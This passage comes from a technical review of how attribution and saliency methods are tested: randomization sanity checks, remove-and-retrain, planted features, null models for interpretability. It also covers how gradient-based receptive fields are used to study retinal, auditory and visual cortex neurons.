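where φ stands for the trained lower layers and g for the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, and a good method should give that pixel no credit before or after. Binder and colleagues show this with VGG-16. After they randomized all the layers above the twelfth, the LRP maps still avoided the surface of a lake and still marked the outline of a fish.

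Strong activations also tend to survive randomization. Suppose a random unit receives input from equal numbers of strongly and weakly active units, and the strong ones are at least five times as active. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the probability of the weak ones contributing more is at most about 6%. In networks with skip connections, such as ResNet-34, part of the signal bypasses the randomized layer. The class scores before and after randomization were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have remained partly unchanged.

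Binder and four of his co-authors helped invent LRP, so they have some stake in the result, but the argument about noise is simple and correct. The argument about surviving features applies only to partly randomized networks, so it can't explain why the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomized every layer of Inception v3. The reconstruction described by Nie and colleagues explains that better.

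Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that researchers should not rank methods by the size of the effect.

### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weight test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up.

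As expected, smoothing raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods the most. But it only reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless smoothing over 50 copies leaves much of the noise in place, noise accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between methods.

Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the credits into B bins by size, calculates the share pᵢ in each bin, and measures the map's complexity by the entropy

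ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The score is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

The idea is that a random network's output contains less information, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. Measuring the change in entropy avoids rewarding a method for noise already in its maps, and it requires only two maps per image. But entropy doesn't depend on where the credit is. If all the credit moved from a dog to an equally large cat, the score would be 0, even though the map had changed completely.

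Methods rank very differently in the two versions of the test. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad in the efficient version. No method was consistently best, and in some settings random credits scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP's epsilon rule.

Hedström and colleagues also measured whether the tests' own results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. At least one revised version scored higher in each of the 16 comparisons, often by only a few hundredths, and no version scored above 0.74. The revised tests are better but still unreliable for ranking attribution methods.

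Despite this criticism, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes its image classifier from the output down and reports rank correlations of absolute credits.

### What passing and failing mean

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed at least a little, so all the methods pass if any change counts. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that gradient × input and LRP can pass after a small modification that makes the labels compete for each pixel. The modification may improve the maps, but passing is not evidence that it does. LIME and SHAP would probably pass on the disguised classifiers that Slack and colleagues built, because the credits these methods assign depend on the weights of the harmless decoy rule.

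A failure is more informative, but it can have several causes. The method may ignore the weights, the similarity measure may mostly detect the outline of the input, or the trained and randomized networks may both respond to the same part of the image. To rule out the last two, a researcher can randomize every layer, keep the signs of the credits, and use images with several objects of which only one matters. If the map still doesn't change, it is useless for finding out what the network has learned.

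Researchers can run a version of the label test on encoding models without retraining the network. The researcher shuffles the recorded responses in time, refits the readout and compares the attributions. With fMRI, she should shuffle blocks of consecutive readings, because neighbouring ones are correlated. If the maps for a voxel look the same after shuffling, they come from the network and the stimulus and contain no information about that voxel.

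### Removing features, with and without retraining

Deletion and insertion curves test how well an attribution ranks features. For deletion, the researcher removes features in order of credit, highest first, and plots the output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so a large area is better.

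In the two-input example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the results are:

| Order | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂, then x₁ | 2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| x₁, then x₂ | 2, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 |

Ranking x₂ first is better on both curves. The curves depend only on the order of the credits, so they can't distinguish between occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which all rank x₂ first but assign different credits.

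The blurring experiment by Binder and colleagues was a deletion test, and it favoured guided backpropagation. This supports the method less than it seems to, because blurring the only object in a photograph will lower the score for almost any class, as Sixt and colleagues pointed out about such tests. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their altered photographs are partly implausible, so the output may fall because the blurred patches are unlike the network's training data. Different ways of removing pixels also give different results.

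Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this in 2019 with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The procedure is to

1. compute an attribution map for every image in the dataset,
2. remove the highest-scoring share of the pixels from each image,
3. train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy,
4. repeat this for larger shares.

The new network has seen altered images during training, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues found that many common methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, were no better at identifying useful pixels than choosing pixels at random. Some ways of combining many noisy maps did better. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) also uses ROAR to test a network that learns to produce masks, and reports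 that the network's maps pass.

Because ROAR retrains the network, however, it is better suited to finding out which pixels contain information about the label than which ones a particular network uses. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their heads, and a map highlights the heads. A network retrained on images without the heads can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The map then scores badly even though it was right about the original network. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label, for example when it follows the outline of a dog.

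### Planted features

Without a list of correct attributions to compare against, researchers can plant a feature in the data and train a network to rely on it. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of pictures are a small example. Researchers still have to check that the network uses the planted feature, for instance by removing the feature and seeing whether the prediction changes.

Adebayo and co-authors used this approach in 2020 to test whether attributions help with debugging. When the background of a photograph predicted its label, the maps showed that the network was using the background. The maps did not reliably identify mislabelled training images. In a user study, participants failed to recognise defective models from the attributions and relied mostly on the models' predictions.

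In experiments published in 2022, Adebayo and other colleagues found attribution maps ineffective for detecting a planted cue that the user didn't know about, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Some maps suggested that a network depended on a cue when it did not. This is a serious limitation, because a developer who suspects a cue can test it without a map, by removing the cue and running the model again.

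Casper and colleagues (2023) planted triggers, small patterns that make a network give a particular wrong answer. They then tested whether 16 attribution methods would highlight the trigger in images that contained it. The methods often failed, even though the test was easier than the problem developers face, since a developer looking for a hidden trigger would not normally have such images.

Planted features are the most direct test of whether an attribution map is right. But they tend to be simple and confined to one place, so a method that finds a coloured patch may not do as well with the many overlapping cues that networks learn from ordinary data.

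### The dead salmon

An experiment on a dead salmon showed neuroscientists the value of such controls. In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put the salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found voxels that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With 100,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.001, about 100 will appear to respond by chance.

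*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs the same kind of check. As an example, the paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model whose weights were all random, then searched each layer's activations for directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations were significant without a correction for multiple tests. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

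The paper concedes that the usual statistical correction would remove the correlations. The probe is a harder case because its result is probably real. A random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can learn that the scrambled versions of "wonderful" and "awful" go with different labels. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about it. Unlike a dead salmon, which has no response to detect, a random network has plenty of structure from its architecture and input.

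The right comparison is therefore with random networks rather than with chance. The researcher runs the same analysis on B copies of the network with different random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Suppose a probe gets 85% of the labels right on a trained network and around 75% on the random copies, against 50% for guessing. The result may well be significant, but only about 10 of the 35 percentage points above chance are due to training. When the paper applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and effect sizes shrank considerably.

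Other controls are narrower. Randomizing only one block shows whether the result depends on what that block learned, and testing a partly trained copy shows when during training the result appears. Many of these controls need no retraining and take at most one extra forward pass. This is an advantage over neuroscience, where researchers cannot randomize an animal's synapses and repeat the experiment.

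### Random networks and learned features

Random networks are also a useful control for learned features, which now often replace neurons in explanations of language models. Researchers commonly find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a related method, cross-layer transcoders.

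In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. To score the features, they had a language model describe what each feature responds to, then tested whether the description predicted the feature's activity. Features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from trained transformers.

A feature of a random transformer may really respond to a particular word, because the word's embedding passes through the network in scrambled form. So a clear description of a feature is not evidence that the network learned it or uses it. Interventions are better evidence. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last digit of Claude 3.5 Haiku's sum changed, and this result depended on arithmetic that a random network can't do.

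Even interventions need a baseline for comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, also produced explanations for random networks. In small models, exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, which the paper regards as the deeper problem. If several explanations fit all the measurements equally well, a lower p-value won't help choose between them, and researchers should report the whole set. They can try to narrow it with more varied interventions, but the paper accepts that it is often unclear in advance which ones will work.

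Some recent work makes such controls a condition for using a method. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a way to interpret a model's neurons from its responses to a fixed set of prompts, and requires nine checks first. Two are null tests, and the researcher should not interpret the neurons if the method fails either one. The other seven measure how much the results depend on choices such as the number and length of the prompts, and the researcher only has to report them. Researchers must repeat the checks for every new model or set of prompts, because results for one model and task have been a poor guide to others.

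## Receptive fields and gradients in models of sensory neurons

Experimenters can estimate how a living neuron's response depends on each part of a stimulus, even though they can't run a backward pass through it. They show the neuron random noise and average the noise patterns, weighting each by the response it evoked. Neuroscientists call this method reverse correlation, and its result, the spike-triggered average, is a standard estimate of the neuron's receptive field. If the noise is Gaussian, this average is also the attribution that SmoothGrad would compute for the neuron.

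### Reverse correlation as SmoothGrad

Let f(x) be the neuron's expected response to a stimulus x. The experimenter shows x = μ + ε, where μ is a fixed background, usually a grey screen, and ε is Gaussian noise with independent elements of variance σ². Over many presentations, the response-weighted average of the noise approaches E[f(μ + ε) ε].

Stein's lemma connects this average to the gradient. For a stimulus with one element, the noise has a density p(ε) proportional to exp(−ε²/2σ²). Differentiating it gives p′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) p(ε), so ε p(ε) = −σ² p′(ε), and therefore

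E[f(μ + ε) ε] = −σ² ∫ f(μ + ε) p′(ε) dε = σ² ∫ f′(μ + ε) p(ε) dε.

The last step is integration by parts. The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero much faster than any realistic response could grow. With more elements, the same argument applies to each one separately, which gives

E[f(μ + ε) ε] / σ² = E[∇f(μ + ε)].

The right side is SmoothGrad at μ, the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. The left side requires only stimuli and responses. (Researchers usually divide by the number of spikes as well, which changes the scale but not the pattern.)

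In the two-input example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2), let μ = (1, 1) and σ = 0.5. The weighted averages are 0.0464 for x₁ and 0.0928 for x₂. Dividing by σ² = 0.25 gives (0.19, 0.37), the same credits as SmoothGrad.

The identity requires Gaussian noise, but many experiments use checkerboards whose squares are either light or dark. Suppose each feature in the example is 0.5 above or below 1 with equal probability. The output is 1.5 when both are low and 2 otherwise, so reverse correlation gives (0.25, 0.25). The average gradient over the four stimuli is (0.25, 0.5), so the reverse-correlation estimate doesn't show that x₂ has twice the effect of x₁. The error is usually small if the response depends on a sum over many checkerboard squares, which is nearly Gaussian, or if the noise is so weak that f is almost linear over the noise's range. If the noise is Gaussian but correlated, the experimenter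 must multiply the reverse-correlation average by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix instead of dividing by σ².

The response function must also stay fixed during the recording. If the neuron adapts or fatigues, the result mixes the gradients of several functions. Random variation in the spike count does not bias the result as long as it averages to zero for every stimulus.

*Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields* (2025) describes the conventional justification for reverse correlation, which assumes that the neuron is linear and that its responses have Gaussian noise. Stein's lemma instead assumes Gaussian noise in the stimulus, and it doesn't require the neuron to be linear. But for a nonlinear neuron, the average gradient can leave out much of its response to stimuli.

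### Measuring the gradient around a photograph

Many models of sensory neurons have the linear-nonlinear form f(x) = g(w·x), where g is a rising function. The gradient is g′(w·x) w, which always has the same pattern, so reverse correlation recovers w up to a scale factor. Now suppose that a neuron responds to local contrast, the average squared difference from a grey level c:

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − c)², so ∂f/∂xᵢ = 2(xᵢ − c)/n.

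Noise around a grey screen drives the neuron strongly, but the spike-triggered average is zero because the positive and negative gradients cancel. The gradient around a photograph is positive where the picture is bright and negative where it is dark.

Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, measured the gradients of ganglion cells' responses around photographs. Ganglion cells are the neurons that send the retina's output to the brain. The researchers flashed the same photograph many times, each time with a different faint checkerboard on top, and averaged the checkerboards, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. Because the checkerboards were faint, this average approximates the gradient at the photograph even though the checkerboard noise wasn't Gaussian.

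The recordings covered 634 cells from six mice and 50 from two axolotls, a kind of salamander. Most cells kept the same preference throughout, either ON (firing more when the light increased) or OFF (firing more when it decreased). But about 14% of the cells in mice and 17% in axolotls switched between the two depending on the photograph.

Goldin and colleagues then checked whether an encoding model had the same gradients. They fitted a small convolutional network to the responses to unaltered photographs and computed its gradients at photographs outside the training set. For cells that switched, the network's gradients matched the measured ones significantly better than those of a linear-nonlinear model, which cannot switch. Comparing gradients is a stricter test than predicting responses, because two models can predict the same response to every photograph and still have different gradients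 at those photographs.

Removing the network's ON filters abolished the switching, so Goldin and colleagues gave mouse retinas a drug that blocks signals from the photoreceptors to the ON bipolar cells, the interneurons that signal increases in light. Afterwards, only 4% of the ON gradients were still detectable, compared with 26% of the OFF gradients. The OFF figure is also low because the cells lost sensitivity during the long recordings, but the difference is significant (p = 0.002) and supports the model's prediction.

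For the cells that switched, a contrast formula like the one above explained almost 80% of the variance in the network's predictions. Goldin and colleagues say the network predicted the real responses only slightly better than the formula did. That seems fair for mice, where the network explained 58% of the variance and the formula 48%, but not for axolotls, where the network explained 74% and the formula 46%.

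### From 10,368 subunits to a circuit

The gradient at a stimulus doesn't show which interneurons produced the response. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) look for them by dividing the predicted response among a network's internal units. The three-layer network predicts the firing rates of salamander ganglion cells from the last 40 time steps of a 50 × 50 pixel film. Its first layer has eight channels, each applying one filter at 36 × 36 positions. This makes 10,368 subunits, which are roughly comparable to bipolar cells.

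The baseline is a grey screen, s = 0, and the path to the stimulus s consists of the weaker stimuli αs. Let u be the output of a subunit's filter for the full stimulus, and let z be the subunit's activation before its ReLU. Along the path, z changes at the constant rate u, so u can be taken outside the integral. The credit of the subunit in channel c at position (x, y) is

A_cxy = u_cxy · G_cxy, where G_cxy = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_cxy dα.

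This is the conductance of the first layer. G is the subunit's average effect on the firing rate along the path, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The credits add up exactly to the predicted rate if the network predicts no response to the grey screen.

The artificial stimuli of classic retina experiments allow a large reduction. If a flash fills the screen, u is the same at all 1,296 positions in a channel, so

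A_c = u_c · Σ_xy G_cxy,

and only eight credits remain. A bar that moves sideways looks the same at every height, which leaves 8 × 36 = 288. Tanaka and colleagues then keep the units with the largest credits and connect them to the ganglion cell with the weights G. Although the network had learned only from natural scenes, it reproduced four known phenomena, and the method gave a circuit for each.

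| Phenomenon | Circuit in the network | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Latency coding: stronger dimming evokes an earlier response | fast OFF excitation; delayed ON inhibition grows with contrast and cuts off the late part | matches an existing theory |
| Motion anticipation: activity runs ahead of a moving bar | one channel excites; inhibition from another cuts off the trailing edge | matches existing theories |
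| Motion reversal: a burst at a fixed delay after a bar turns back | one channel drives the burst; inhibition from another cuts it off, more strongly if the bar turned further away | matches a model with ON and OFF pathways |
| Omitted stimulus response: a burst when a flash is missing from a regular series | one OFF and two ON channels | new |

In the omitted stimulus response, the burst comes later when the flashes are further apart. One earlier model explained this delay by oscillations in the bipolar cells that adapt to the rhythm of the flashes, but recordings from these cells suggest that they do not adapt this way. Another model reproduced the delay in the start of the burst but not in its peak.

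In the network, the OFF channel produces the small responses to the individual flashes, and the two ON channels produce the burst. One ON channel has a filter that peaks early and has a long tail, so the channel adds up several flashes and contributes more when they come quickly. The other has a filter that peaks later and decays fast, so it responds only to the last flash and contributes equally at every flash rate. When the flashes are far apart, the late channel dominates and the burst peaks later. This mechanism is a hypothesis that physiologists can test.

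The choice of baseline matters here too. Tanaka and colleagues also computed credits for the moments of the film, using an uninterrupted series of flashes as the baseline. These credits were concentrated at the first missing flash. With a grey baseline, a missing flash can't get credit, because the screen is grey at that moment in both the film and the baseline.

The circuits leave part of the computation unexplained because the weights G depend on the stimulus. In motion reversal, the burst occurs because G quickly changes sign. The later layers cause this change, but the reduced circuit doesn't show how.

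### Do the model's units match real interneurons?

*Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, compared the network's units with recordings of 43 interneurons from other retinas. The researchers showed the same flickering checkerboard to the retinas and the network. For each interneuron, they then looked for the unit with the most similar activity, searching every position of 16 unit types, eight from each of the first two layers.

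Searching the network's units for the best match to each interneuron would find some correlation even if the network were random. A better standard is how well each interneuron correlates with its best match among the other recorded interneurons. The network's best matches were about as close, which is impressive for a network fitted only to ganglion cells, although most of the recorded interneurons were OFF cells.

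But two cells with the same activity can have different effects on a ganglion cell. Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that a unit in their model's second layer can excite some targets and inhibit others, whereas most retinal cells do only one or the other. The match is therefore better evidence for the model's filters than for the signs and sizes of the credits.

The study also revised two of the four circuits. It attributes latency coding to differences in timing between excitation and inhibition within the ON pathway and within the OFF pathway, rather than only between the two pathways. This better fits older experiments in which the OFF pathway still showed latency coding when drugs blocked the ON pathway. The study attributes the omitted stimulus response to two OFF channels and one ON channel, instead of one OFF and two ON. These three channels alone reproduced the main features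 of the response in a simplified model, but the retina may produce it differently.

In 2019 the method gave a latency circuit that matched the accepted theory, and in 2023 it gave one that corrected the theory. Agreement with earlier theories is therefore weaker support for the method than it appears. The new account may well be better, but an experimenter would have to silence the proposed cell types to confirm it.

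The results also depend on the stimuli used to fit the network, because attribution can't reveal a mechanism that the model never learned. A network fitted to white noise did not produce the omitted stimulus response and lacked the ON channel needed for it. Real ganglion cells can distinguish a moving object from motion of the whole scene. Networks fitted to films of swimming fish could do this too, but networks fitted to jittered photographs could not.

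### Receptive fields that change with the sound

A ReLU network is linear while the same units stay active, so at any moment it applies a single linear filter to the stimulus. Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, use this filter as a receptive field that changes with the stimulus. They compute it by deleting the inactive units and multiplying the remaining weight matrices. The result is the network's Jacobian, which for a single output is the plain gradient, D(x) = ∇r̂(x).

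Their hidden layers have no constants, so the predicted response is exactly

r̂(x) = D(x)·x + b,

where b is the constant of the output layer. Gradient × input is therefore complete for a baseline of zero. It also equals Integrated Gradients, because multiplying the whole input by a positive α leaves the same units active. The disadvantage is that doubling every value in the input always doubles the predicted response above b. If the response levels off as a sound gets louder, only the compression built into the model's input can account for it.

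The data came from five people with epilepsy who listened to 30 minutes of stories while they had electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment. Keshishian and colleagues fitted a separate network for each of 97 recording sites. Of these, 50 were in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly nonprimary. Each network predicted the strength of the 70–150 Hz signal, which reflects the firing of nearby neurons. The input was the last 400 milliseconds of a spectrogram with 32 frequency bands, or 1,280 numbers.

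The networks predicted held-out sentences better than a linear model at 87 of the 97 sites. The share of variance explained, adjusted for noise, rose by an average of 0.07 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 in the superior temporal gyrus. Keshishian and colleagues then identified three ways in which the receptive fields changed:

| Change | What happens to the receptive field | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus |
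|---|---|---|---|
| Gain change | gets stronger or weaker but keeps its shape | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |
| Temporal hold | stays tuned to a sound feature as the feature recedes into the past | about 100 ms | about 160 ms |
| Shape change | becomes tuned to different features | 38.8 | 46.8 |

The differences in temporal hold and shape change were significant, but the difference in gain change was not. Temporal hold lets a site give a long response to a brief sound, whereas a linear filter can respond for longer only by blurring the timing of the sound. To measure shape change, Keshishian and colleagues shifted the receptive fields in time to remove temporal hold, arranged them as the columns of a matrix, and divided the sum of its singular values by the largest one. This ratio is 1 if the shape never changes. Most sites had only one main cluster of receptive fields, so the shape seems to vary around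 one pattern more often than it switches between distinct ones.

Gradients can differ between networks that predict equally well, so it matters whether these receptive fields are stable across networks. Keshishian and colleagues trained 20 networks per site, leaving out a different twentieth of the data each time, and kept only the receptive-field values that had the same sign in at least 19 networks. Any two of these networks shared about 95% of their training data, which makes agreement more likely, but the results were also consistent across random initialisations. The comparison between regions is less certain than its p-values suggest, because the tests treated the sites as independent although they came from only five people.

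Goldin and colleagues point out that these receptive fields come from a model, not from measurements in the brain. Adding faint noise to the sentences would in principle allow the same test as in the retina, but it would require many repetitions, and recording time with patients is short. Animal experiments allow longer recordings. For *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits* (2024), Wingert, Parida and colleagues recorded single neurons in the primary auditory cortex of awake ferrets. They used a network's changing receptive fields to find each neuron's tuning subspace, the set of sound patterns that combine to determine its response.

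### Most exciting images and newer models

In visual cortex, researchers often use gradients to search for the best stimulus instead of describing the response to a given one. Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019), in *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, trained a network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to natural images. They then synthesised the image with the highest predicted response for each neuron and treated it as the neuron's receptive field. The usual way to find such an image is to start from noise and repeatedly take a small step along the gradient:

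x ← x + η∇r̂(x),

where η is the step size. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) searches for the most exciting coloured films for ganglion cells in mice.

A neuron's most exciting image is easy to test, because the experimenter can show it to the animal, but it can be a poor summary of what the neuron does. Suppose a neuron responds to contrast with a grey halfway between black and white. Every image whose pixels are all either black or white then evokes the same maximum response. With n pixels there are 2ⁿ such images, and the search returns only one. The gradients around several photographs would show much more clearly that the neuron responds to contrast.

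A large gradient doesn't guarantee that the brain can detect a change in the stimulus. For a small change δ and a response with standard deviation σᵣ, the change in the mean response is about |∇f·δ|/σᵣ standard deviations. A highly variable neuron can therefore have a steep gradient and still carry little information. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (2024) models both the sensitivity and the noise of a population of ganglion cells, then calculates how well their responses distinguish similar stimuli.

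Speech recognition networks can also supply the features for an encoding model. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (2025) uses their layers to predict spike counts in squirrel monkeys, in windows as short as 20 milliseconds. At most recording sites, the best layers predicted spiking better than a linear receptive field did, and at some they explained nearly all the explainable variance. Receptive fields traced back through these layers to the sound would depend on what the network had learned in order to recognise speech, and two layers that predict a site equally well might give different receptive fields. Comparing several layers, and networks with random weights, would show how much the receptive fields depend on the choice of features.

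*Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (2026) uses a network built to predict upcoming input. The network's units fire in patterns that resemble those of ganglion cells in macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders. This is evidence about why retinas might work as they do, but matching firing statistics is a weaker test than predicting a particular cell's response to each stimulus. Unless a researcher matches a unit to a recorded cell, the unit's receptive field describes only the network.

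## Image attributions compared with visual cortex and behaviour

Vision researchers use attribution maps in two ways. Some explain an encoding model's predicted response to find out which parts of a picture drive a particular neuron. Others compute the map for a class score, such as "dog", in a network that names objects, and compare it with the parts of the picture that people or monkeys rely on. This second kind of network has not been fitted to brain data, so a close match would suggest that it and the brain recognise objects in similar ways.

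Much of this work concerns the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway that is important for recognising objects. The usual encoding model of an IT neuron is a linear readout from a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well such readouts predict responses to held-out images.

### Response maps from IT neurons

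For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT responses better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) report in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that this trend has reversed. Across 104 networks and three IT datasets on the Brain-Score website, the fit to IT declined as ImageNet accuracy rose.

A single score per network doesn't show what the network gets wrong, so the next comparison used recordings by Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone that map a neuron's response across a picture. Two monkeys looked at a red dot while the same photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds at each of many positions around it, 256 for one monkey and 49 for the other. Each neuron responded only to a small part of the visual field, and each position put a different patch of the photograph there, so the average responses at these positions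 map how strongly the neuron responds to each patch. Each monkey saw 14 photographs. The recordings covered 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in the other, all in regions known for responding to faces.

These maps look like attribution maps, but they show the response to each patch separately and don't divide up the response to the whole picture. The networks' maps are of the same kind. Linsley and colleagues passed each photograph through a network, cut the grid of features into patches, and fitted a linear readout to predict the response to each patch from its features. They scored each network by the rank correlation between predicted and recorded responses across the patches of a held-out photograph, divided by the noise ceiling.

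They tested 135 networks, and in all three sets of recordings the more accurate ones tended to fit worse. Transformers, self-supervised training, extra training data and training against adversarial attacks did not change this. But one of their examples supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, namely that higher accuracy doesn't improve the fit. A small ConvNeXt with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3% predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%.

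The maps show that the neurons responded to faces, to other objects, and to things that usually appear with a face, while the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded strongly to the background instead. This difference may explain the decline.

Faces are not an ImageNet category, so face-selective neurons could be an unfair test. Linsley and colleagues reply that the Brain-Score datasets, which come from object-selective neurons, show the same decline. That is a good answer about the decline, but the explanation in terms of backgrounds has less support because it rests on 28 photographs.

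### Training a network towards human maps

Linsley and colleagues then used attributions to change the networks. Their neural harmonizer trains a network both to recognise objects and to have gradient maps that resemble human ones. The human maps cover about 200,000 ImageNet photographs and come from ClickMe, an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object.

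Let g be the network's gradient map for a photograph and h the human map. Training minimises

L = L_class + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²,

where L_class is the usual classification loss and the last term penalises large weights θ. Pᵢ reduces a map to the i-th of several resolutions, z rescales it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ⁺ sets negative values to 0. Comparing the maps at several resolutions rewards a network for highlighting roughly the right area even if the details differ.

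The six networks trained this way predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of the 135 ordinary networks in all three sets of recordings. The six had ordinary architectures, so the training seems to matter more than the architecture. They still explained only 50–60% of the variance.

Data on human behaviour improved predictions of neural responses in monkeys, but the human maps may help simply because they mark where the object is. Training networks towards plain outlines of the objects would be a useful control. If these networks predicted IT equally well, the finer detail of the human maps would not be needed to explain the improvement.

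Harmonizing also changed which features appeared to drive the neurons. Linsley and colleagues used CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's predictions into a few recurring visual features and finds the image patches that best illustrate each one. For one region in one monkey, CRAFT attributed most of the harmonized ResNet-50's predicted response to parts of faces, arms and heads. It attributed the ordinary ResNet-50's predicted response to backgrounds, oriented edges and a mixture of body parts. The harmonized account is more credible because that network predicts the neurons better, but both accounts are hypotheses.

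### Why a neuron that prefers bodies responds to an object

Some IT neurons respond more to bodies than to objects on average, yet respond strongly to certain objects. A gradient map of the predicted response can show which part of such an object matters, but not what that part has in common with a body. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, try to show both by explaining the predicted responses to an object and a body together.

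They first fit an encoding model, r̂ = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ, to a neuron's responses to bodies only, where aᵢ is the activation of feature i in a late layer of a ResNet-50. Multiplying each activation by its readout weight gives a list u with elements uᵢ = wᵢaᵢ, which describes an image in terms of the features relevant to that neuron. The similarity between an object and a body is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

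s = (u_object · u_body) / (‖u_object‖ ‖u_body‖).

The method picks a similar body from among those that drive the neuron strongly. It then computes a map for each image,

M = Σᵢ βᵢGᵢ,

where Gᵢ is the gradient of feature i with respect to that image's pixels, smoothed and scaled to length 1, and βᵢ is feature i's share of the similarity s. An ordinary gradient map of the predicted response would use wᵢ in place of βᵢ.

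Suppose there are three features:

| Feature | Readout weight w | Activation for object | Activation for body | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 is the only feature that both affects the neuron and occurs in both images, so only its gradient enters the maps. The ordinary gradient would weight features 1 and 2 equally, although the object doesn't contain feature 2.

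When all activations are zero or positive, the βᵢ add up to s, so the length of M can't exceed s. A dim map therefore indicates that the two images have little in common. However, the maps do not satisfy completeness. They also lose the sign of the readout weight, because βᵢ depends on wᵢ². If the weight of feature 1 were −1, its β would still be 0.55, and the map would highlight a feature that lowers the response.

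Lappe and colleagues recorded from two body-selective regions in macaques. They fitted the models to images of a computer-generated macaque in various poses, then used them to choose objects for each site from a set of 6,857, including those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. The predictions for objects correlated significantly with the recorded responses at 93.7% of sites in one region and 95.3% in the other. Including these extremes makes a correlation easier to detect than it would be with random objects, but models that had learned only from bodies could not have predicted the responses to objects unless bodies and objects shared some of the relevant features.

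The maps often matched a part of an object with a part of a body. Long, thin parts matched arms and shoulders, for example, and some compact objects matched crouching bodies. The same object could match a leg at one site and a torso at another. Other objects evoked strong responses but had dim maps, so their features were either missing from the body images or not captured by the model.

Integrated Gradients, without its final multiplication by the input, gave almost the same maps as the plain gradient. So the maps don't depend much on the choice between these two methods, but this agreement doesn't test whether the neurons use the highlighted parts of the image. Showing the monkeys only those parts, as Lappe and colleagues suggest, would test this directly.

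### Equal predictions for different reasons

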